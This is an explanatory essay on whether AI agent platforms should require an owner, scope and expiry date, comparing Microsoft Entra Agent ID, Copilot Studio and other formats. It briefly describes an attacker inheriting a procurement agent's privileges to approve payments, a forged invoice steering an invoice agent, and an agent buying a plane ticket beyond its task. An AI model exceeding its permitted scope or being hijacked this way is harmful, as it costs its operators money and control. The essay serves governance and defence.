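# Should AI agent platforms require an owner, a scope and an expiry date before an agent can run?

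## What the rule would require, and of whom

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as calling tools or changing records, with limited human direction. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed exact definition. Most agents, though, do some of their own planning and decision-making over several steps to reach a goal that a person sets. An agent platform is a product or service on which people build agents, give them access to other systems or run them. On Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, an employee can make an agent mostly by writing instructions.

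Companies have not adjusted their record-keeping to how easily staff can create agents. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes workplaces where agents created by staff soon become part of daily operations, but the organisation treats them as productivity aids rather than as software that will need maintaining for years. One proposed remedy is for the platform to prevent an agent from running until its record includes the name of someone accountable for it, a limit on what it may do, and a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. These three entries make up the agent's accountability metadata.

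### The invoice agent

In a hypothetical case, a finance manager at a mid-sized manufacturer builds an agent on 1 March to match supplier invoices to purchase orders. Every night it reads the shared invoice mailbox, finds the order for each invoice and posts an entry to the ledger. It only needs permission to read invoices and purchase orders and to write one kind of ledger entry. The manager gives it full write access to the ledger because that takes one click, while narrower access requires a ticket to the IT department.

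In the first week of September she leaves for another company. Human resources closes her account, but the agent has its own credentials and keeps posting entries. In October the company changes its tax codes, nobody updates the agent, and the accounts team starts finding entries no one can explain.

The agent is now orphaned, meaning that it still runs but nobody able to answer for it has any connection to it. It was orphaned for a month before anything went wrong, and it might have stayed that way for years without trouble. NHI Management Group's *Orphaned Agent*, a glossary entry from a training provider on software identities, also says that an orphaned agent may work correctly all along. The entry covers more than departures, whereas Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025), a notice to administrators, applies "ownerless" to agents whose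 creators have left the organisation. If the finance manager had moved to the sales department or forgotten about the agent, the gap would have been the same, but there would have been no leaver's paperwork to reveal it.

In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper mostly about who controls the frontier AI laboratories, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (October 2026) observe that an agent stores an instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who had that purpose has moved on. They would have each agent carry the name of an owner, a one-line statement from that owner of what the agent is for, only the permissions that task needs, and "an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it". They compare this with a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited, revocable control in writing, and with a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless legislators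 renew it.

Those are analogies rather than tests. The passage specifies a consequence only for the expiry date, after which the agent stops. A platform rule also has to specify what happens to an agent whose owner field is empty or out of date.

### What each field would have changed

The accountable owner is the named person or group responsible for the agent. If that field had been filled in, the accounts team in October would have found the name of someone who left in September. The field therefore has to be kept up to date, but automatic updates can go unnoticed. Microsoft's platform requires such a person or group, which it calls a "sponsor", and transfers a departing sponsor's agents to that person's manager. Microsoft warns that nobody is alerted unless the customer sets up notifications. Without them, the record would look complete, but the new owner would not know the agent existed.

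IMDA accepts a department as the owner. For consequential decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person with defined authority and rule out a committee or a job title. A group can still oversee the agent after one member resigns, but each member can assume that someone else is watching. For the invoice agent, it seems better to name a person and keep a group as backup. This would still depend on the person having some reason to care, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the name is only decoration if the record can't change anything.

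Scope means the limits on an agent's purpose, data, tools and permissions. Declared scope is what the builder writes in the record, and enforced scope is what the system allows. The finance manager could truthfully have written "matches supplier invoices to purchase orders" and still left the agent with full ledger access. Only enforced scope would have confined October's bad entries to one type. IMDA's general advice is likewise to block a tool with an access control rather than rely on a prompt that tells the agent to leave it alone.

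Excess access matters more when an attacker finds it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a scenario similar to the invoice case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The scenario is hypothetical, like the finance manager, but it shows why a scope set once and never revisited is a weak control, even if the first decision was reasonable.

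An expiry date is the date on which the agent or its access stops unless someone renews it. Suppose the invoice agent had a three-month term, and the finance manager renewed it on 1 June and again on 1 September, days before she left. The agent would then run without an owner until 1 December. That is a long time for bad entries to pile up, but the agent would stop even if nobody noticed that she had left. But if it was working well, invoices would go unmatched on the night of 1 December, and the accounts team may learn that the agent existed only when they see the backlog.

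Expiry can be tied to the end of a task instead of a date. *AgentFacts* (2025), a proposed standard for verified facts about agents, describes a financial-analysis agent that receives extra permissions for a regulatory report and returns to its baseline permissions once the report is submitted. The rule would require a person to decide that the agent should continue. The short-lived access tokens common in computing don't meet this requirement, because a one-hour token can renew itself every hour for ten years.

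Of the three fields, expiry is the easiest to leave off similar lists. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) lists fourteen items as minimum governance for small and medium-sized companies, including an agent register, a business owner, a technical owner, a purpose statement, a permission model and a kill switch. The list does not include an expiry date. A kill switch stops an agent only when somebody decides to use it, and in the invoice case nobody was there to do so.

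### Who has to do what

The rule would place duties on several parties. The builder fills in the owner, scope and expiry date. The owner, who may be someone else, accepts the role and renews it. The company keeps its staff directory current and decides how long a term may last. The distinctive duty falls on the platform provider, which must refuse to run an agent that doesn't meet the requirements. IMDA's framework now treats platform providers as separate from the firms that build applications and the organisations that deploy them, so the duty could be assigned to a party the framework already recognises.

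*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a different approach, a public register that would list agents as legal objects, with their function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy. Deployers would receive legal protections in return. The paper also describes the European Union's database, in which providers must enter high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market. The database records that a system exists and who provides it, but an in-house invoice matcher would be unlikely to appear there. Somebody also has to discover that a firm has failed to register with an authority, whereas a platform that enforces its own rule stops the agent automatically.

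### Five strengths of enforcement

"Require an owner" can mean very different things in software. Here are five versions, from weakest to strongest, as the finance manager would encounter them on 1 March.

1. An optional field. The form has a box for the owner, and she may leave it empty.
2. A pre-filled default. The platform puts her own name in the box, because she is the one logged in, and a date three months off in the expiry box. She can change either or click past both.
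3. A required choice. The box is blank and she cannot go on until she enters something. Her name will do, and so will "Finance" or "asdf".
4. A required value that the system checks. The platform compares her entry with the staff directory and rejects anything that is not a current employee or an existing group. Her name passes, correctly.
5. A run gate. The platform repeats the check whenever the agent is due to run, and stops it once the owner has left the directory or the date has passed.

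Only the run gate would have touched the agent in September. Everything else on the list acts on 1 March, when nothing was wrong.

A mandatory blank field is a required choice, although people often call it "making ownership the default". A default is the value that applies when nobody chooses another, so a finance manager who does nothing gets an agent with her name on it. If the choice is required, she gets no agent until she fills in the field. Evidence that people tend to keep preset values therefore applies to the pre-filled box. We can't use it to predict what people will type into an empty box that blocks their work, or use findings about compelled answers to predict how many people would keep a preset expiry date. The stricter rule also does not always produce a more accurate record. The manager's pre-filled name was correct on 1 March, while people faced with a blank box may type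 "asdf" to get past it.

One product can include both a default and a required choice, at different levels. A vendor might ship a platform with the mandatory field switched on and let each customer's administrator switch it off. The administrator then faces a default, and if she leaves it on, the finance manager faces a required choice. Research on defaults would help predict how many administrators leave the rule on, but not the quality of what the finance manager types.

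The rule would also have to define what it means for an agent to stop when its expiry date passes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents halt and refer the matter to a human reviewer in uncertain situations generally. They also recommend designing agents to keep working in part when something fails. Applied to an expiry date, the first recommendation would shut the invoice agent off on 1 December. The second might let it keep proposing matches but not post them, which would spare the accounts team most of the backlog and remove most of the danger.

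### Where a check can sit

The platform can check for an owner, a scope and an expiry date when someone creates or publishes the agent, when it enters a catalogue, when it requests an access token, or every time it runs.

A builder knows best what an agent is for when she creates it, but she is also least sure then that she will keep it, and a check at that point requires a form for every experiment. A check at publication avoids this but misses agents that their makers never share. The invoice agent could easily be one of those, since the finance manager needed no one else to use it.

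A related weakness of a catalogue check is that a program can still run when it isn't listed. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Microsoft 365 admin centre, blocking an agent made in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only its availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The check can also miss drafts, because the admin centre can show draft agents from Copilot Studio but not yet from Microsoft's other building tools.

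An access token is the credential that an agent presents to another system, here the ledger. A check at this point covers agents no matter where their makers built them, provided the ledger accepts only access tokens. The six agencies ask for something similar. They want a trusted registry of agents, denial of access to any agent or key not in it, and a periodic comparison between the registry and the agents actually running. If the finance manager had pasted her own password into the agent, the check would identify the agent as an employee.

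The last possibility is a check at every run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which each agent has a record of its purpose, risk class, owner and tools. One policy flags an agent at deployment if its purpose, risk class or owner is missing. The invoice agent would pass in March, and the policy would not check it again in September. At the start of each task, another policy compares a fingerprint of the running agent with the one on file and flags any difference, which would catch an agent that somebody had altered since registration. A platform could create a run gate by checking the owner and expiry date at the start of each task too. An agent that never finishes a run would need the check at intervals instead.

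Some people doubt that any of these points is the right one. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that an agent may exist for a single task, that anyone who can call a programming interface can create one, and that a registration step performed by a person "will either be skipped or will become the bottleneck". It proposes controlling agents at the moment they act. The objection is weak for the invoice agent, which runs every night from one definition and needs only one registration. It is stronger where agents start other agents by the hundred. Those helpers would have to inherit the owner and expiry date of the agent that started them, and their scope could be no wider than that agent's. The objection is correct for an agent run entirely outside the platform, because a platform cannot block a run it does not host, though the ledger can still refuse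 the token.

A platform can't tell from an agent's owner and expiry date whether a particular payment is acceptable. A rule such as "an agent that has read one client's files may not touch a rival's" depends on what the agent has already done, so a system has to check it at each step. The owner, scope and expiry fields would supplement such controls but could not replace them.

### What would count as better governance

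Better governance means fewer orphaned agents, less excess access, faster containment when something goes wrong, and in the end less harm. Completed forms would not show that governance had improved. A platform could report an owner for every agent the day after it introduced the rule, and a ledger those agents can access would be no safer.

The first of these, the number of agents without owners, is the easiest to count and the easiest to make look better than it is. Microsoft's admin centre displays this number beside a button for assigning an owner. Each assignment lowers the number, even if the new owner has never heard of the agent. A better measure would come from asking a sample of owners what their agents do and whether the company still needs them. The number also falls when people move their agents to a platform without the rule, so it means little without some estimate of how many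 agents run elsewhere.

Excess access is the difference between what an agent may do and what its task requires. It can be roughly measured by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those it has used over, say, three months. For the invoice agent, this would show full write access to the ledger but only one kind of entry written. Containment is measured by how long it takes, after the first odd entry, for someone with the authority to stop the agent to do so. It also matters whether that person can stop it without having to ask a former employee how.

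Harm is the measure that matters, but it is also the hardest to use. Serious incidents may be rare in any one company, and a firm that adopts a run gate is probably doing other sensible things, so a year with few incidents is weak evidence that the gate works. The measure should also include harm that the rule itself causes, such as suppliers going unpaid over Christmas because the invoice agent stopped on 1 December, or the hours that owners spend renewing agents nobody had reason to doubt.

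## What agent platforms require today

Microsoft refuses to create an agent identity unless the request names someone accountable for it. An agent identity is an account that an AI agent uses to get access to other systems. These accounts are kept in Entra, the directory where Microsoft's business customers keep accounts for their staff and software. The service that provides them, Entra Agent ID, became generally available in April 2026, according to devicebase's *General Availability* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's release notes.

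### The sponsor rule

As of May 2026, Microsoft required every new agent identity to have at least one sponsor, a business person who decides whether the agent is still needed. The sponsor is Microsoft's version of the accountable owner. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages settings and credentials, and that role was optional.

An employee who creates an agent may never notice that Entra requires a sponsor, because Entra enters her name if she doesn't choose someone. If she names a colleague, Entra records only the colleague. Administrators with special rights over agent identities don't become sponsors automatically, because Microsoft doesn't want them to be responsible for every agent they help set up. When a program creates an agent with no person signed in, the program has to supply the sponsor. A developer could satisfy this rule by writing one name into the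 program and using it for every agent the program creates.

The sponsor has to be an account or group in the directory, so "asdf" would fail. Guest accounts, such as one for an outside contractor, are allowed, and so are some groups, including those whose membership Entra determines from staff records. That kind of group suits the invoice agent quite well, since a finance group defined by department would update when the finance manager was replaced, without anyone editing a list. But an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including up to five groups, and every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights. With that many sponsors, the accounts team could have an accurate list and still not know whom to call.

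Entra creates agent identities from a blueprint, a template that holds their common settings and permissions. It also requires a sponsor for the blueprint, but not for the blueprint principal, the account that represents a blueprint inside one customer's directory and can create agents there. Each agent created by that account still needs a sponsor, but a company using another firm's blueprint may have no named person responsible for the account itself.

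*Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, a record of a September 2026 change to Microsoft's documentation, shows that sponsors can disable or delete agents, but only a technical owner or an administrator can re-enable or restore them. Making an agent easier to stop than to restart seems safer, but a sponsor who has to ask IT to undo a mistake may hesitate to switch off an agent that is behaving oddly.

Microsoft has meanwhile made blueprints easier to create. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft to Allow Users to Create Agent Blueprints*, reported that from early November any user would be able to create one unless an administrator turned the permission off. Redmond welcomed the new control but objected to the permission being on by default. The sponsor rule still applies to these blueprints. It requires each one to have a named sponsor, but it doesn't require anyone else to approve it.

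### When a sponsor leaves

It is unclear whether customers must configure Entra before it will replace a departing sponsor. In June 2026 Microsoft described the transfer to the sponsor's manager as automatic. But in May it had listed the same transfer among the tasks an administrator can add to a lifecycle workflow, a set of steps that Entra carries out when an employee changes jobs or leaves. During the preview period, Microsoft described workflows that notified the customer, who could then assign a new sponsor.

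These descriptions may be compatible. Entra might transfer the agents of every employee who leaves without any setup, and the workflow task might be for employees who change jobs or for companies that want to control the timing. Or "automatically" might mean that the transfer needs no further action once an administrator has set up the workflow. Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear which is right. A company that depends on the transfer should set up the workflow anyway, and can use a test account to check what happens.

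Microsoft promises the automatic transfer only when a sponsor leaves the organisation. If the finance manager moved to sales, her name would stay on the invoice agent unless an administrator had built a workflow for job changes or somebody edited the record. The administrator also has to add separate tasks to email the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors.

### From optional to mandatory identities in Copilot Studio

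The sponsor rule applies only to agents that have an agent identity. Copilot Studio, where the finance manager might have built her invoice agent, didn't always create one. Microsoft made identities mandatory there in stages:

- **November 2025.** Microsoft offered agent identities as an optional preview, according to KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID*, a news article from November 2026.
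- **March 2026.** Microsoft's *Automatically create Entra agent identities for Copilot Studio agents (preview)* still told administrators to switch the feature on separately for each environment, a partition that companies use to keep teams or projects apart. Microsoft later gave 18 March as the date when Copilot Studio began creating identities for all new agents automatically.
- **May 2026.** Companies could still opt out for a whole environment, but Microsoft called the opt-out temporary.
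- **May or July 2026.** The opt-out ended. KBY Technologies found both months in Microsoft's documentation and could not reconcile them.
- **August and September 2026.** Microsoft began letting customers move older agents to the new identities on 24 August and started automatic migrations in September, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation and notices.

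July is the more likely end date for the opt-out, because Microsoft's Q&A page still listed the option in May, though the page may have been out of date. The difference matters little for agents created now. It matters more to a company that opted out in the spring, because some of its agents may still be waiting for migration.

Copilot Studio creates the agent's identity and adds the agent's owner as its sponsor, so the builder doesn't fill in a sponsor form. Simform, a software company, notes that this happens before publication, so even a draft that nobody has shared has a record in the directory. Customers can't substitute an identity of their own. According to KBY Technologies, if an administrator disables the blueprint that Copilot Studio uses, perhaps because it looks unfamiliar, new agents fail to get an identity, and copying or restoring agents fails too. Copilot Studio therefore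 blocks creation when Entra can't create the agent's account, but not when the sponsor doesn't know what the agent does.

### Which Microsoft agents remain outside

In May 2026, agents made with Agent Builder, a tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, did not have or need an agent identity. Simform describes the same exclusion after the July change. These agents can still have a recorded owner, but Entra's sponsor rule does not cover them.

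Microsoft gives administrators ways to manage agents whose owners have left. Its August 2025 controls let administrators delete or block ownerless agents made with Agent Builder or a related toolkit, but those agents kept running until an administrator acted. From October 2025, according to Microsoft, administrators could also transfer shared Copilot Studio agents to a new owner, which removed the old owner's access. Both controls help a company that looks for ownerless agents, but neither automatically stops an agent when its owner leaves.

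Some older Copilot Studio agents may still use app registrations, the accounts that Entra gives to ordinary software. Others have the new identities, but Microsoft acknowledged in May that some of these might not have sponsors yet. In June Microsoft was still advising customers not to move their busiest agents to the new identities, because the only method was to rebuild each one by hand, which could break its connections. This changed when migrations began in August, but for several months companies had the most reason to leave the agents they relied on most on the older accounts. Custom-built agents can also run on ordinary software accounts.

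As of June 2026, Microsoft Foundry, a platform aimed more at developers, gave an agent its own identity only when somebody published it. Until then, the agent shared one identity with the project's other unpublished agents. A sponsor of the shared identity would be responsible for all of them. Sharing an identity saves a lot of paperwork during experiments, but a reader of the logs couldn't tell from an entry under that identity alone which agent had acted.

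### Inactivity is not expiry

Microsoft does not require an end date when somebody creates an agent identity, and its tools for retiring agents were incomplete for much of 2026. In March, a customer asked how to notify an owner when an agent had gone unused for 30 days. Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, did not support this yet. In May, answering a question about expiry, Microsoft (2026) said that companies could require periodic reviews of their agents but that these were "handled manually".

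By October Microsoft had a ready-made policy for inactive agents. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, describes how it works:

1. After 60 days without activity, Entra notifies the agent's owners and sponsors.
2. After 90 days, it disables the identity.
3. After 455 days, it deletes the identity.

That leaves a year between disabling and deletion to recover the agent. Every customer can use the policy, but an administrator has to switch it on. The administrator can exclude particular agents and add a fallback address for notices about agents with no owner or sponsor, but can't change the three periods. The policy was still in preview on 29 October 2026, and Microsoft didn't recommend preview policies for production use. Bradley recommended turning it on anyway, after checking for agents that run only at certain times of year.

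The policy would never disable the invoice agent, which runs every night. It would also miss most of the orphaned agents that can do serious damage, because an agent has to be active to post bad entries or send data to the wrong place. It might disable an agent that prepares the annual accounts, even if its sponsor is attentive, and the sponsor couldn't switch it back on. If the agent had no technical owner, which Entra allows, an administrator would have to re-enable it before it could prepare the accounts.

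Closing inactive identities is still reasonable, because an unused identity has permissions that an attacker might exploit, and closing it does little harm if nobody needs the agent. But this policy covers only agents that a company seems to have stopped using, whereas an expiry date also requires somebody to decide whether to keep an agent that is still working.

Microsoft's custom lifecycle policies are closer to the proposed rule. According to the log of documentation changes, administrators can use them to require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. They can also use them to set grace periods and choose what Entra does when an agent fails to comply. A company could use reconfirmation to put the invoice agent on a three-month term. These policies were also in preview in late October, and they require a paid licence.

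Entra requires a sponsor when an agent is created, but Microsoft evidently expects some agents to have none later. Companies wouldn't need a policy on minimum sponsors to check for missing ones if every agent kept a sponsor for as long as it ran. The fallback address in the free policy also suggests that Microsoft expects gaps.

### Dates on access

Entra can also set an end date on some of an agent's permissions while leaving the agent in place. It does this through access packages, which are bundles of permissions that a company grants together. As of June 2026, the agent's sponsor receives a notice as the end date approaches and can request an extension if the company's policy permits one. The request may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses those permissions.

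Suppose the invoice agent's permission to write to the ledger came from a package that ended on 1 December. After that date, the agent could keep its identity and might still be able to read invoices, but it couldn't post entries. This would remove the permission that caused the trouble and disrupt much less than deleting the agent.

Access packages and their time limits are optional. A package controls only the permissions an agent receives through it, so any permissions from the agent's blueprint would remain after the package expires. Microsoft also lets an agent request a package for itself. A person has to review the request only if an administrator has set that requirement, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee a human decision.

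### Limits on what agents may do

Entra limits some permissions without asking the builder to declare a scope. New agent identities start with few permissions, some of them inherited from their blueprint, and Microsoft blocks them from holding the most powerful administrative roles in the directory. These limits would keep an invoice agent from becoming a general administrator of the company's user accounts, but they wouldn't stop the finance manager from giving it full access to the ledger, because only the company knows that invoice matching requires less.

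Copilot Studio's defaults can also widen an agent's access. KBY Technologies reported in November 2026 that Microsoft adds Work IQ, which connects agents with a company's workplace data, to every new agent by default. Operations that change data are also on by default. The company's permissions and policies still apply, but a builder who wants an agent only to read documents has to notice the setting and turn it off.

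Conditional Access, Entra's system for deciding whether to issue an access token, provides a stronger check. Administrators can write rules in it that apply to agents, and one of Microsoft's examples allows tokens only for agents labelled as approved. A company could withhold that label until an agent had a sponsor, a written purpose and a review date, and remove it when any of these lapsed.

That would be a run gate, or very nearly one, but the company would have to build it and keep the labels current. Microsoft recommends starting in a mode that only records what the rule would have blocked. The rules for agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra then evaluates the user. They also don't cover access by API key, a fixed password for software, and don't work for customers who rely on Microsoft's basic security defaults. The gate could work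 for the nightly invoice agent, which runs under its own identity. An assistant that the finance manager opens and uses with her own permissions would need a different rule.

### Catalogues and shared formats

Amazon's AWS Agent Registry is a catalogue where a company's staff can look for agents and tools. An entry must be approved before staff can find it, but an agent can run without this approval. Approval can still reduce duplicate work and help staff choose an agent that somebody has reviewed.

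Shared technical formats require even less information about who is accountable. The A2A protocol is an open standard for communication between agents, and each agent publishes an Agent Card that describes it. Version 0.3 of the specification, from July 2025, requires the card to include a name, a description, a web address, version numbers, the forms of input and output the agent supports, its capabilities and a list of skills. Naming the organisation that provides the agent is optional, and there is no field for a responsible person or an expiry date. The list of skills helps other agents find one that offers what they need, but it does not limit the agent's permissions.

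The MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, is a public catalogue of servers that connect AI models to tools and data. An entry needs a name, a description and a version. The publisher must also prove control of the account or internet domain that appears in the name. That check makes impersonation harder and connects each entry to somebody at the time of publication. But the registry lists servers that agents use, not the agents themselves, and the person who published a server has no particular responsibility for an agent that calls it.

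Developers can also build agents without registering them anywhere. The Python version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a programming library released in March 2025, requires only a name to define an agent. Instructions and tools are optional. It would be odd for a library to require an expiry date, since the developer could remove the check.

### Which fields platforms enforce

The table compares what each product or format requires with what it leaves to the customer. The Microsoft entries combine documentation from May to November 2026.

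| Platform or format | Accountable owner | Scope | Expiry | Point of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra Agent ID | Sponsor required; often filled in automatically | Some powerful roles blocked; other limits set by the customer | Optional, through access packages or preview policies | Creation; later checks if the customer sets them up |
| Copilot Studio | Agent's owner added as sponsor | Work IQ and its write operations on by default | No required date; Entra's optional controls available | Creation, before publication |
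| A2A Agent Card, version 0.3 | Provider organisation optional | Description and skills required, but not enforced as limits | No field | None for accountability |
| MCP Registry | Proof of control over the publisher's name | Description required, but not enforced as a limit | No field | Publication |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No field | Instructions and tools optional | No field | None for accountability |

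Microsoft's enforcement varies in strength. The finance manager gets a pre-filled default, while a program that creates agents without a signed-in user has to supply a value that Entra checks. Microsoft can also block an agent from running, but only if an administrator writes the access rules or switches on policies that are still in preview. A company that keeps Microsoft's default settings gets a sponsor's name when an agent is created, but no date by which anyone must confirm that the agent should continue.

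Expiry is the weakest of the three fields. None of the products and formats in the table requires an end date, and Microsoft's only ready-made policy for retiring agents acts on those that have already stopped working. If an agent still runs every night after losing its owner, Microsoft lets the customer set a deadline but doesn't set one itself. Scope is only slightly stronger. A required description doesn't restrict what an agent can do, but Entra automatically denies agents some dangerous permissions.

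## Why the rule might work, and why it might not

Entra can make sure that a new agent has a named sponsor, but the name alone can't prevent a bad ledger entry. Filling in an owner, a scope or an expiry date reduces harm only if other steps follow.

### What an owner needs

Four conditions would have had to hold for the owner field to prevent October's bad entries:

- The name belongs to someone who has the role now.
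- That person knows about the agent and understands it well enough to notice a mistake.
- They have the power to pause it or reduce its access.
- They lose something by ignoring it, if only through an awkward meeting with the finance director.

Each condition can fail separately. For example, an automatic transfer can put the right name on the record without that person knowing. An Entra sponsor can disable an agent, but on a platform where only IT can do that, the owner would have to wait for IT while the bad entries piled up. No platform can supply the last condition, because it depends on the employer.

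If each condition held for 80% of agents, independently of the others, all four would hold for only 41%. The conditions probably aren't independent, because someone who expects to be held responsible for an agent has a reason to find out what it does. The consequence has to fall on a person or a company. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison could deter them.

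Recording an owner's name can also help after something has gone wrong, and this requires much less. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that agents carry identifiers linked to an "agent card", which could record an agent's intended scope, its permissions and the people and companies behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator hears that an agent is running financial scams, uses the identifier to find the card, and asks the company operating the agent to investigate or shut it down. At the manufacturer, even the departed finance manager's name would have led the accounts team to her old department. An owner field should therefore shorten investigations more reliably than it prevents incidents.

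### What a scope needs

A declared scope can reduce harm if the platform enforces it through permissions, or if a person or a monitoring program compares the agent's behaviour with its record and steps in when the two differ.

A scope can't be enforced if the ledger software offers only full access or none, and an agent's actions can't be compared with it if the wording is too loose to violate, such as "finance support". Chan and colleagues expect real-time monitoring to work best for clear rules, such as limits on the tools an agent may use. A scope written as a list of systems and actions would therefore be easier to check than one written as a purpose, although a new owner would most want to read the purpose.

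Even a fully enforced scope leaves a gap. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody approved. Suppose a fraudster emails a forged invoice that copies the details of a real purchase order. The agent reads the email and records the invoice, both of which it has permission to do, and the company may pay the fraudster. The scope would still limit the damage, because the fraudster couldn't use the agent to change a supplier's bank details.

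### What an expiry date needs

An expiry date depends on fewer people because it takes effect without the owner doing anything. Its failures are also easier to notice, because somebody will complain if an agent stops by mistake, whereas an agent whose ownership record is out of date keeps running unnoticed.

An expiry date achieves little if owners renew it without reviewing the agent, or if the agent holds a password that the platform doesn't control. Chan and colleagues also note that a user could get around a limit on how long an agent may run by launching another for the same purpose, with the same inputs and memory. The platform would then show a new agent with a new date, even if nobody had reviewed the work for years.

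The rule's main drawback is that it can stop an agent people need. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an agent that someone turns off after it has sent two of five meeting invitations. They suggest that agents prepare a fallback, such as a script that tells the two invitees the meeting may not happen. The invoice agent could cause a worse problem if it stopped after posting an entry but before marking the invoice as processed, because it might post the entry again when somebody restarted it. Expiry is easier to plan for than an emergency shutdown, since everyone can know the date months ahead and the platform can let the agent finish its current invoice.

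The platform could also set more than one expiry date for an agent. *AgentFacts* proposes separate validity periods for different kinds of information about an agent. A platform could use the same idea to ask an owner to confirm her role every month and the agent's purpose once a year.

### Why ask at the start

On 1 March, the finance manager could have explained the invoice agent in two minutes. In October, the accounts team had to work out from ledger entries what it was for, who had approved it and whether they could safely switch it off. Technical records can't provide some of this information. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

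Skipping the form also saves time for one person and creates work for others. The finance manager avoided a ticket to IT, and her former colleagues spent days dealing with the consequences. Economists call this an externality, and a common remedy is to make the person who causes the problem deal with it. Kolt would allocate liability partly by who could have prevented the harm, judged by their access to information and their ability to change the agent. The finance manager had both when she built the agent.

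But a builder can only describe the agent as it is then. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues note that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates. This is a reason to require all three fields together, because a renewal date gives somebody a reason to correct the owner and scope. It also suggests not requiring them until the agent first requests access to something important. An experiment that can read only a test spreadsheet hardly needs a named owner, but an agent that can post to the ledger does. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) similarly finds identifiers most justified where AI systems can have a large impact, such as by making financial transactions or contacting people.

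### When the name is only a formality

One objection is that the required owner will be in charge in name only, without the time or information to supervise. This is plausible if one person owns many agents. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Most of these aren't agents, since the count includes service accounts and access tokens. But an employee who did own 80 agents on three-month terms would face 320 renewals a year. At ten minutes each, these would take more than 53 hours, and a busy employee would soon start approving them in batches.

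A formality can also mislead people who rely on it. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that sites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Careless sites apparently had more to gain from a certificate. Agents inside one company don't compete for customers, but a security manager who sees that every agent has an owner may stop looking for neglected agents.

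Supporters can reply that an owner's name entered without thought still gives investigators a place to start, and that the expiry date works even if the owner isn't paying attention. They can also propose a limit on how many agents one person may own. These are good replies to the claim that the rule is useless, but the rule could still create false confidence if a company treats a filled-in owner field as proof that somebody is watching the agent.

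### When the wrong person takes the blame

The opposite worry is that naming an owner will matter too much, because that person may be blamed for things they couldn't control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone forms when people assign responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. In the summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the moral version protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. *Why do blame humans when automation fails?*, published by Slate in 2016, uses airline pilots as its example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but the pilots remain legally responsible for it.

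Suppose the finance manager's successor inherits the invoice agent along with thirteen others. He has been in the job for five weeks when the bad entries appear, and his name is on the record. His employer may discipline him and consider the matter closed, even though the company and the platform had made full access the easy choice. Shavit and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company running the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. In the worst case, someone who could not reasonably have prevented the mistake is held responsible for it.

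Responsibility for an agent should not be limited to the people who control it. Kolt cites the legal scholar Oliver's warning that companies could then escape liability by failing to control their agents. Kolt avoids this problem by asking who could have prevented the harm. By that test, the finance manager should answer for the excess access, and her employer for making the safer choice slow and for handing over fourteen agents without a briefing. The successor should answer for what he ignored after he had a fair chance to learn about it.

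Naming an owner also need not move legal liability from the company to an employee. Shavit and colleagues want at least one "human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they count corporations as human entities. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If the company is already accountable to outsiders, the named owner's job is to know about the agent and act. A fair version of the rule would let people decline the role and give those who accept it the power to stop the agent and time to examine any agent they inherit.

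Both objections can be true of the same company if its staff ignore the owner's name until something breaks and then find it is the only name they have.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have mostly proposed agent identifiers to help outsiders, such as a bank or customer deciding whether to deal with an agent. Shavit and colleagues compare these identifiers to business registrations, and would keep identification optional in many circumstances but let the other party demand it before a high-stakes interaction. Chan and colleagues call the underlying step "identity binding", which means verifying someone's identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private until someone had a legitimate reason to ask for it.

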